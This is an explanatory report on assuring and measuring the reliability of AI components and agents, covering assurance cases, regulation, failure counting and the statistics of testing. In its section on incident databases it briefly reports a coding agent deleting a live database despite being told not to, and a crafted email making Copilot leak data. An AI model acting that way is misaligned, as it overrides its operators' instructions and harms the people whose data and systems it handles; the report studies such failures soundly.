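An operating limit confines a learned component to the conditions that its evidence covers. The software checks the operating envelope, which would otherwise only be described in a document. Al-Refai and colleagues cite ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards from inadequate functions. The standard emphasises defining the conditions in which a vehicle may operate, detecting when it has left them and then triggering a safe fallback.

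For the grid adviser, the software could withhold a recommendation if the temperature is outside the range in the training data, or if rooftop solar has grown by more than 10% since the last test. Combinations of conditions are much harder to check. Sorting temperature, wind, cloud, demand and solar capacity into ten bands each gives 100,000 combinations. Ten years of half-hourly data contain only 175,200 records, and most fall into a few common combinations. A very cold, still, foggy morning could pass every separate check even though the training data contained nothing like it. Engineers can train a second model to detect unfamiliar combinations, but that model is hard to verify too.

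Limits on actions are often easier to verify than limits on conditions. If the operator let an AI agent buy reserve, it could cap the agent's spending at £50,000 a day, and the cap would hold however badly the agent reasoned. Doshi and colleagues derived a rule that works the same way and stops their calendar agent from emailing private details. But Al-Refai and colleagues found that formal verification and runtime monitoring were rarely used with AI agents in any of the four fields they surveyed, which include power systems and vehicles.

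### From a safety requirement to evidence

An assurance case combines the limits, monitors and test results into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Reviewers can see which evidence supports which claim. The University of York's method for machine learning, AMLAS, builds such a case in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

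Engineers start with a requirement for the car. When it is 50 metres from the crossing, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The engineers then translate this into requirements they can measure on the model. For example, the model must locate a feature to within five pixels and identify people in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do so in all the lighting the car will meet, whatever the person's pose.

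Next, the team specifies the data. The images must show the road from the height and angle of the car's own camera, and must include sunlight, cloud, headlights on country roads and street lighting. Labels must mark the part of each pedestrian nearest the road. To show why such details matter, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. A written requirement for balance would have exposed this imbalance before training.

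The team trains the model on one set of data and verifies it on another. The verification results support the claim that the model meets its requirements. Expert reviews or simulations support the claim that those requirements are right for the car. Further tests show whether the model still works once it is in the car.

Laying out the chain also shows where it is weak. Suppose an accuracy of 0.93 means the detector finds 93% of the pedestrians in each image. If its misses were independent, it would miss the same pedestrian in three consecutive images only about 0.03% of the time. But if it keeps missing pedestrians in dark coats, it could miss close to 7% of pedestrians in all three images. The requirement needs to cover a sequence of images to distinguish these cases.

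AMLAS takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a simulated pedestrian emergency brake and counts 34 pieces of evidence for one learned component. Developers would have to revisit many of them after retraining. Hawkins and colleagues allow lighter requirements for a learned component if conventional parts provide a backup, so a good monitor can reduce the work. Their method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so it suits the adviser's forecasting model better than the language model that writes the explanations.

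### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the same logic to AI tools that aviation companies use. In a September 2026 paper, it says such a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output (EASA, 2026). If people rely on the output in safety work without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

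For AI systems in general, EASA suggests that regulators ask companies for evidence on several points:

- what the system is for, where it may operate and what nobody should use it for
- how the company selected, labelled and protected the data
- how the system performs in normal, abnormal and borderline conditions
- whether the human role is realistic when something goes wrong
- how staff will detect drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment

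Much of this framework is still a proposal. In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to AI that operates with little or no human intervention.

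There is also little experience to test the framework against. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) reports that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms is still in research and development. It cites a review of existing aviation standards that found no adequate way to verify datasets or trace a requirement to a trained model.

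In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, and favours starting with lower-risk applications. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and approving aviation products that use machine learning.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) requires an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI in a vehicle is acceptably safe. It supplements ISO 21448 and the older standard for electronic faults. For other industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI by how well existing functional safety methods can cover it. Where those methods fall short, developers need additional evidence or a design in which conventional parts provide the safety function. ISO and IEC have been drafting a follow-up, TS 22440, to turn the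 report's guidance into requirements.

American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint considerations for AI in 2024 that start from existing nuclear engineering principles and emphasize how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it failed. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies led by those of the United States and Australia issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance advises against letting language models make safety decisions and calls for human oversight and systems that fail safely.

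The EU AI Act has the widest reach. It classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers will need risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic records and evidence of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also design for human oversight, although a legal duty does not make that oversight effective. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

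It is debatable whether the grid adviser would count as a safety component, since the operator bought it to save money but uses its output to prevent blackouts. The program that enforces the minimum reserve would probably fall outside the Act, because it follows fixed rules that people wrote.

### Tasks with no simple check or no safe fallback

Nobody can write a simple rule to catch a radiology model's mistakes, because nobody can write a rule for recognising tumours. Software can check that every number in the grid adviser's explanation matches the input data, but it cannot easily check that the stated reason is the real one. Engineers who insist on a verifiable monitor would have to give up many of the tasks for which learned components are most valuable.

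Engineers can sometimes limit the harm a model's errors cause. For example, a hospital could let a model move an image up the doctors' queue but never remove one. A doctor would still read the image of a patient whose tumour the model missed, though perhaps later if other images had moved ahead. The hospital would give up the time it could have saved by skipping images the model classifies as normal, and doctors would have to keep reading the images it didn't move up as carefully as before.

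Checking a weaker property may also be enough. A car's monitor does not need to distinguish a pedestrian from a bicycle if distance measurements show something solid within stopping distance. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends Simplex to perception and lets the learned and safety components cooperate. However, a monitor that brakes for every solid object will produce more false trips and may react too late to a person about to step into the road.

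The other requirement is a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback may be to circle in clear airspace until someone finds a better plan. A fallback that is safe for one machine can cause harm when many use it at the same time, as Waymo's waiting cars did in San Francisco.

Two safety limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone. One proposed design deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft might enter the zone to avoid the ground. That is clearly the right choice here, but engineers have to rank the limits before such a conflict happens, and the ranking is hard to verify because it depends on judgements about harm.

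### When the decision comes before the argument

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. They missed the fire hazard it should have revealed.

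AMLAS leaves room for the same problem. If a model fails verification, Hawkins and colleagues allow the team to revisit the data, the training or the requirements. This is reasonable because a failed test may reveal a badly chosen requirement. But a team with a launch date could also measure an accuracy of 0.91, lower the requirement from 0.93 to 0.90, and still produce an argument with evidence for every claim.

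A company can make this harder by recording its thresholds before testing, having an independent team approve any change to them, and paying that team to look for reasons to reject the system. A regulator could check how often the company's assurance cases have delayed or stopped a launch. If none has, the company's systems may be very safe, or the company may be writing its assurance cases after deciding to launch.

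## Can AI failures be defined and counted?

To calculate a failure rate, engineers need a count of failures and a record of how much the system was used over the same period. Pan and colleagues believe they can get both for AI systems if they define failure in advance and log every use. Sceptics reply that deciding whether an AI system has failed often requires judgement, that many failures go unnoticed, and that few organisations record how much they use their systems.

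The grid adviser example partly supports both sides. The operator can count forecasting errors within a day, but the written explanations are harder to score. Suppose the adviser recommends extra reserve mainly because the wind forecast is uncertain, but its explanation mentions only cold weather, which is also a factor. One engineer might call that misleading, while another might find it acceptable. If the stricter engineer would reject 20 of 100 explanations and the other only 10, the adviser's failure rate on explanations would be 20% or 10%, depending on who scored them.

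A written rule can settle what counts as a failure. For example, an explanation could be counted as a failure if it leaves out the factor with the largest effect. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, but different engineers who apply it should get similar counts. Unnoticed failures and missing records of use are more serious problems, because no definition can fix them.

### Disengagements per mile in California

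Self-driving cars are the best example of counting that works. Companies that test them on California's roads must report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, and also how far the cars drove. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019, using the model

N ~ Poisson(e^(α + βt) × x).

N is a company's number of disengagements in month t, and x is the miles its cars drove that month. α sets the starting rate and β sets the trend. The rate per mile is multiplied by e^β each month, so an e^β of 0.93 means the rate falls by 7% a month. The ranges below are approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

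| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox but only about a seventh as many per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's drove fewer than 100,000. Comparing the raw counts would therefore have ranked the two companies in the wrong order.

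The table also shows why Waymo's apparent improvement may be due to chance. In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its average. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so its monthly count should typically have been within about three of the number the model predicted. The real counts varied more than that, which statisticians call overdispersion. Bad weather or a new route might cause several disengagements in the same month. Waymo's variance was 2.03 times the variance under the model, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error of its trend by the square root of 2.03, or about 1.4. This correction widened Waymo's range, nearly all of which had been below zero, so that it clearly included zero.

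Cruise's and Pony AI's disengagement rates fell steeply enough that the declines held up after the same correction. If Cruise's trend held throughout the two years, its disengagements per mile would have fallen by about 80%. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. A simple model can support this useful decision, but only if the company has mileage records.

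These data are old and don't show how the companies' cars perform today. A disengagement is also not a crash. A cautious test driver will take over more often than a relaxed one in the same car, and a driver who is looking at a phone, as in Tempe, may not take over at all. A company can lower its rate by testing on easier roads, and the monthly totals hide differences between vehicles. The analysis measures well how often cars left autonomous mode on the routes and with the drivers each company chose, but that is only loosely related to how dangerous the cars were.

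Driverless taxis have nobody behind the wheel to take over, so regulators would have to count something else, such as stoppages.

### Outages and worse answers

Researchers can also count outages of language-model services, because the companies publish them on status pages. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected every report from eight services run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. ChatGPT's MTBF was 4.0 days and its MTTR was 3.6 hours. For Anthropic's Claude, the figures were 4.8 days and 3.2 hours. Mishra and colleagues calculated an MTBF of about ten days for ChatGPT from a narrower set of incidents.

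Chu and colleagues say that ChatGPT fails less often than Claude, but this holds only for the median gap between failures, which was 2.0 days for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Claude. The mean gap was longer for Claude. Both medians are far below the means because failures came in clusters separated by long quiet periods. If failures had arrived at random at a constant rate, the median gap would have been about 69% of the mean, or 2.8 days for ChatGPT and 3.3 for Claude. A customer who planned around either mean would therefore see one failure closely follow another more often than expected.

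Downtime also depends on how companies count it. OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage, which affects a minority of users, as 0.3 minutes. This reduces ChatGPT's 5,185 minutes of outage over 19 months to 2,744 and raises its availability from about 99.4% to 99.7%. The weighting is reasonable for the company, but customers in the affected minority lose the whole minute.

Recovery times can also leave out the start of an outage. During a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, complaints began to rise at about 5:30 p.m., but the official recovery time was measured from 5:56, when OpenAI began investigating. Only 6% of the reports in the study included a later account of the cause, so outsiders can count these failures but usually can't determine why they happened.

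Wu's newer registry runs to October 2026, but it can't easily show whether companies have started recovering faster. The disruptions that affected developers lasted 3.6 hours on average, excluding any shorter than an hour.

None of these figures measures the quality of a model's answers, which can get worse while every server is running. OpenAI notes on its status page that it reports availability as an aggregate across customer tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ.

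In September 2025, Anthropic documented such a case, in which three infrastructure faults had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread work between servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

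The servers kept responding throughout, so a measure of availability would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's quality tests did not catch it either, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users noticed, but their complaints were inconsistent because the faults affected some people repeatedly and others not at all. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations behind the complaints.

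Once Anthropic's engineers understood the cause, they could search their logs and count the misrouted requests. But the 16% measures only misrouting, and nobody knows how many of those requests got a worse answer as a result. The case supports the sceptics on detection, since weeks passed before anyone had a count. It also shows that a company with good logs can count some hidden failures afterwards, once it knows what to look for.

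User complaints are a poor substitute for such logs. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) classifies the problems people report with language models, including performance that declines over time. Some of those declines will be real, but people also give a model harder tasks as they get used to it, and then notice more mistakes.

### Incident databases

Collections of AI incidents cannot give failure rates on their own, because they don't record how much the systems were used. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathers 487 public reports about AI agents from 2022 to 2026. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. In another, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, although no customer is known to have been harmed.

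Such a registry can't show which agent fails more often, because it doesn't show how many tasks each one completed. Suppose it lists ten failures for one agent and five for another. If the first completed a million tasks and the second 10,000, the second failed 50 times as often. If the task counts were reversed, the first failed 200 times as often.

The share of incidents that caused harm is no more useful as a measure of risk, because it depends almost entirely on how each case came to light. Across the whole registry, 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, involved real harm. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild or accidents without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records that came from researchers demonstrating a weakness or reporting one to a supplier. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share would fall even if agents had become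 no safer.

One prolific author can change the measured rate of harm. Kumar and colleagues found harm in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI had itself acted. A single security blog supplied 75 of those 336 records, and none of the 75 involved harm. Excluding them raises the share to 31%.

Among those 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of cases where a person had to approve the agent's actions and 54% of cases where the agent was fully autonomous. This difference may be due more to what security researchers choose to test than to human approval preventing harm. Only two records in the human-approval group came from real attacks or accidents, and the rest were demonstrations and reports of weaknesses. The autonomous group had 33 records from real attacks or accidents.

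The curators marked the cause as debatable in 113 of the 487 records, where it could have been the agent, a person or an attacker. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the first reviewer's choices, so the study has no measure of how often two reviewers would agree independently.

Voluntary reports have the same problem in aviation. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation and states that its reports cannot show how often incidents occur. The agent registry is still useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a set of 1,054 test cases for agents and found that every test involved an attacker, whereas 92 of the registry's real-world records were safety failures without one.

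### Running the same task again

Testers can avoid the problem of missing records by giving an agent the same task several times themselves and counting how often it succeeds. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A company that uses the agent for the same job once a day would therefore have about a 57% chance of at least one failure within eight days.

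Whether runs fail independently matters a great deal. Imagine a second agent that always completes the same 90% of its tasks and always fails the other 10%. Its average is also 90%, but it would pass all eight runs on 90% of its tasks. This agent is much easier to manage, because a company can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else. Real agents seem to fall between the two. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of run data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

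The broadest study of repeated runs is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

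The researchers measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and then averaged across tasks. A model scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but results still varied from run to run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

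The agents handled tool failures well but sometimes went wrong after a harmless rewording of the instructions. Recent models were better at estimating their overall chance of success. On the general tasks, though, they were not noticeably better at telling which answers were wrong, which operators need to know to decide what to check. Newer models broke fewer rules in the customer service tests, where the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

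Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one score, and find that it improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose quickly. This is a good reason not to judge agents by accuracy alone, but it does not mean that agents fail as often as they used to. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score, even though it is completely unreliable under the usual engineering definition. A newer model can therefore fail much less often and still improve little on the combined score.

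The customer service tasks also show how hard it is to define failure, even in a controlled test. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, the models' measured accuracy rose significantly. Some of the "failures" in the full set had been caused by errors in the test. A grid operator that buys an agent based on a published score cannot easily tell whether similar errors affected that score.

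### Does the failure rate stay constant during a long task?

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, so testers need a measure of length. METR uses the time that a skilled person would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation for how success falls with length, a constant hazard rate. Each extra minute of human work would then carry the same risk of failure, and the 50% horizon would act like the half-life of a radioactive atom. With a horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t would be

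S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The chance is 80% when t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon.

Real agents have shorter 80% horizons than a constant hazard rate would predict. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was even wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR tested in late 2025 on its original set of tasks. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes. A constant hazard rate would then predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. These estimates are rough, with a range of under 2 hours to more than 20 for the 50% horizon, but the gap is in the same direction as in the earlier results.

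One explanation is that hazard rates fall as a task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early stages is likely to finish. Ord came to favour this view in 2026. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would give the same result. If 80% of tasks had a half-life of seven hours and the other 20% had one of ten minutes, with a constant hazard rate within each task, the agent would complete about 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks. This is almost exactly what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5. The hard tasks lower the success rate even at short lengths, while the easy ones make it fall slowly as tasks get longer.

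Zhao proves that if each task is run only once, no amount of data will let METR's curves separate these two explanations. Repeated runs can help. If the hazard rate is constant, two runs of a 30-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of a 60-minute task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, and so for any mixture of them. The long run should be more likely to succeed than both short ones if hazard rates fall during a task, and less likely if they rise.

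Zhao found no model in METR's data with clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. On the original set of tasks, the evidence pointed to rising rates for the five leading models. On METR's newer set, it pointed to rising rates for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test on runs started at different times. But when Zhao kept only tasks whose length was measured by timing people rather than estimated, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise.

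The rising rates may therefore come from poor estimates of task length. The test also assumes that long tasks contain the same mix of difficulty as short ones, which Zhao could not check. Even if the result is correct, it could mean either that agents accumulate mistakes as they work or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an AI. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that hazard rates accelerate as agents take more steps, but it measures exposure in steps rather than minutes of human work, so the two results cannot be combined directly.

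The estimated length of tasks that an AI system can complete with high reliability depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. With a constant hazard rate, Claude Opus 4.5 would complete 99% of tasks that take a person about four minutes. If engineers instead draw the type of curve METR uses through the 50% and 80% figures and extend it, Claude Opus 4.5 would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven seconds. Kwa and colleagues said they had too little data to measure horizons confidently even at 95% success, so neither figure is a safe basis for deciding what an agent may do unsupervised.

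### Records that would settle the question

The most useful missing record is a log of ordinary work. Pan and colleagues want a shared repository of failures in real use. It would also have to include the tasks that went well, because calculating a failure rate requires the total number of tasks. Companies already hold much of this information, but they regard it as commercially sensitive, and some of it contains customers' private data. They could publish totals for each system version and type of task without releasing the conversations.

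A log still won't contain the failures that nobody noticed, so someone has to look for them. Suppose controllers report 40 misleading explanations among the grid adviser's 17,520 recommendations in a year. An engineer then checks a random 400 of the others and finds six more. That is 1.5%, which suggests about 260 unreported failures in the year, so the controllers would have reported fewer than one in seven. With only six failures in the sample, the number unreported could be anywhere from about 100 to 570, but even 100 would mean that most misleading explanations went unreported. If a second engineer checked the same 400 without seeing the first one's results, the operator would also learn whether its definition of a misleading explanation was clear enough to use.

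Resolving the dispute over long tasks requires an experiment. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, such as the first quarter, the first half and the whole of one programming project, and repeating each length many times. Researchers could then see whether risk builds up within a task without assuming that short and long tasks are equally difficult.

Regulators could ask for some of these records now. New York, for example, could ask its utilities to state in their twice-yearly AI reports how many recommendations each system made, how many of those staff rejected and how many errors a random check found.

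## Can testing show that dangerous failures are rare, and for how long?

Suppose the grid operator will accept at most one dangerously low recommendation in 10,000. An adviser that fails twice as often as that would still have an 82% chance of completing a trial of 1,000 recommendations without a failure. A convincing trial has to be long enough that an adviser that fails too often would probably not pass. The adviser also has to stay the same during the trial and for some time afterwards, because the result applies only to the system that was tested.

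### How long a test has to run

If each recommendation has the same independent probability p of a dangerous failure, the chance of n recommendations in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95% confidence, which means that a system with a failure rate right at the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For a limit of one in 10,000, the adviser has to make about 30,000 recommendations without a dangerous failure, which takes about 20 months. For a system in continuous use, the required number of failure-free hours is 3 divided by the hourly failure limit. To show that it meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a system would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without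 one.

An adviser needs a failure rate well below the permitted limit to have a good chance of passing. With half the permitted rate, it would get through 30,000 recommendations without a dangerous failure only 22% of the time. With a tenth of that limit, it would do so 74% of the time. If one dangerous failure occurs, the operator needs about 47,000 recommendations in total to make the same claim.

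The calculation also assumes that every recommendation is an independent test. But the 48 recommendations for one day depend on the same weather forecast, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If they always did, the operator would get only one independent test a day, and 30,000 tests would take 82 years. The actual time needed lies between the original figure and 82 years, and the operator can estimate it from how often errors occur on the same day.

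### Why extremely low rates are out of reach

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot show that software meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examines ways to shorten the test. Engineers could fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the falling failure rate, but checking that the trend continues down to the limit would take about as long as the original test. They could also build several versions of a program and multiply their failure rates, but that works only if the versions fail independently, and showing this by testing also takes too long.

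Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a rational observer should believe after a long run without failures. If the observer starts out with no view about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has a 50% chance of working for another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of working for another million. They concluded that mathematical proof, good development methods and experience with similar products could support somewhat stronger claims but could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

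In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. A fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To show that it was 20% better, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years.

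These arguments are convincing for very low failure rates but are weak objections to testing in general. The grid operator can check a limit of one in 10,000 in a few years at most, but it could not check a limit of one in a billion, so engineers who need such a limit have to look for other evidence.

### Adding what engineers already know

The calculations above leave out what engineers know about a system before the test. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) add this knowledge with conservative Bayesian inference. An engineer states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some very low value. The method then considers every set of beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

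In a simple version, let θ be the initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than ε, and let p be the limit that the system has to meet. The worst case is that a good system fails at exactly ε and a bad one at a rate just above p, because those are the hardest to tell apart. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

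Suppose earlier simulations and a careful review of the data make the operator's engineers 90% confident that the adviser fails less than once in 100,000 recommendations. They would then need about 8,300 recommendations, instead of 30,000, to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000. If they were only 80% confident at the start, they would need about 17,300.

The saving is useful, but it is too small to make testing to aviation's limit practical. Engineers who began with 90% confidence in a failure rate ten times lower than the limit would still need 830 million hours of testing, or about 95,000 years. As Littlewood and Strigini warned, they would need to have most of their final confidence before the test began.

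*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent. It shows that a long run of tests without failures eventually makes assessors less confident in the software, unless they had enough confidence at the start. When failures come in clusters, a long run without failures may mean that failures are rare, or only that the next cluster has not arrived.

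The starting beliefs therefore need to be well founded. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing them on evidence such as verification of a car's safety subsystems. Such verification is easier for a simple emergency brake than for the neural network that recognises pedestrians. An engineer employed by the supplier may also be too ready to claim 90% confidence, so an independent assessor should set the figure before seeing the test results.

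Staged deployment uses the same reasoning more modestly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company expands a fleet only as fast as its safety record allows. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a serious crash has a 91% chance of driving another million without one. If it does, the company can make the next expansion slightly larger. This limits the harm while evidence accumulates, but the public bears the remaining risk.

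### Simulation and accelerated tests

Simulation can produce miles much faster than roads can, and it can concentrate on dangerous situations. Engineers then combine how often each situation occurs in real life with how often the system fails in it:

failure rate = sum over situations of P(situation) × P(failure in that situation).

Suppose the adviser fails in 5% of simulated storm fronts. If a storm front affects one half hour in 1,000, storms contribute a failure rate of one in 20,000. If the real figure is one half hour in 200, they contribute one in 4,000, which exceeds the operator's limit. The simulation is the same in both cases, so the calculated rate depends on weather records as much as on the adviser. It also leaves out situations that nobody thought to simulate, which may add a lot to the real rate.

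Simulation is very good at exposing unsafe systems. *TeraSim* (2025) reports that Autoware Universe, a free self-driving program, crashed about every 240 miles over about 6,000 simulated trips. The simulator supplied the true positions of surrounding objects, so the test left out perception errors. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same program in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The program crashed about every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they required.

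A 30% error in the simulator would not change the conclusion about Autoware, but it would matter a great deal for a car close to human performance. For extremely rare failures, engineers would have to show that the simulator omits almost nothing important.

Manufacturers have another way to shorten a test, which is to make conditions harsher. They might run a pump hotter than normal and use a known physical law to convert a month in the laboratory into years of ordinary wear. Pan and colleagues apply this idea to AI in three ways, taken from earlier work by Hong and colleagues:

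- Use-rate acceleration runs more tasks in the same time. An operator could replay ten years of weather through the grid adviser in one night.
- Input-data acceleration makes the inputs harder, for example by adding errors, deliberate attacks or an unusual mix of cases.
- Environment acceleration makes the surroundings harder, for example with bad weather or tools that stop responding.

Replaying ten years of data is useful and takes few resources, but a second replay adds no information if the forecasting model always gives the same output for the same input. The other two methods find weaknesses quickly, but they have no equivalent of the pump's physical law, so nobody knows how many years of normal use correspond to an hour of testing with corrupted weather files.

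*Quantitative Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability and Resilience* (Faddi and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a test can measure. Faddi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and lorries, then attacked it with two methods. One changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and the other repeats this in several smaller steps. The researchers varied the strength of the attacks, counted the misclassified images and retrained the classifier as they went.

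Pan and colleagues report that accuracy could fall and then recover during retraining. Statistical models tracked the discovery of errors better when they included the strength and mix of attacks and the learning rate, which controls how much the classifier changes at each training step. An engineer could use the results to compare two training methods under these attacks, but not to estimate how often the classifier makes mistakes on ordinary photographs or on photographs altered in other ways.

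### What Waymo's miles can support

Evidence from very large fleets comes from real use rather than artificial conditions. A million copies of a system in continuous operation accumulate 3 billion hours in 125 days. But the evidence arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk, and every copy may have the same fault.

Waymo has the largest public record for a self-driving system. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rate with that of human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the places where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes that cause any injury, because people do not report about 32% of them to the police.

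The table gives approximate counts worked out from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges treat the human rate as known and come from an exact Poisson calculation, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
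| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

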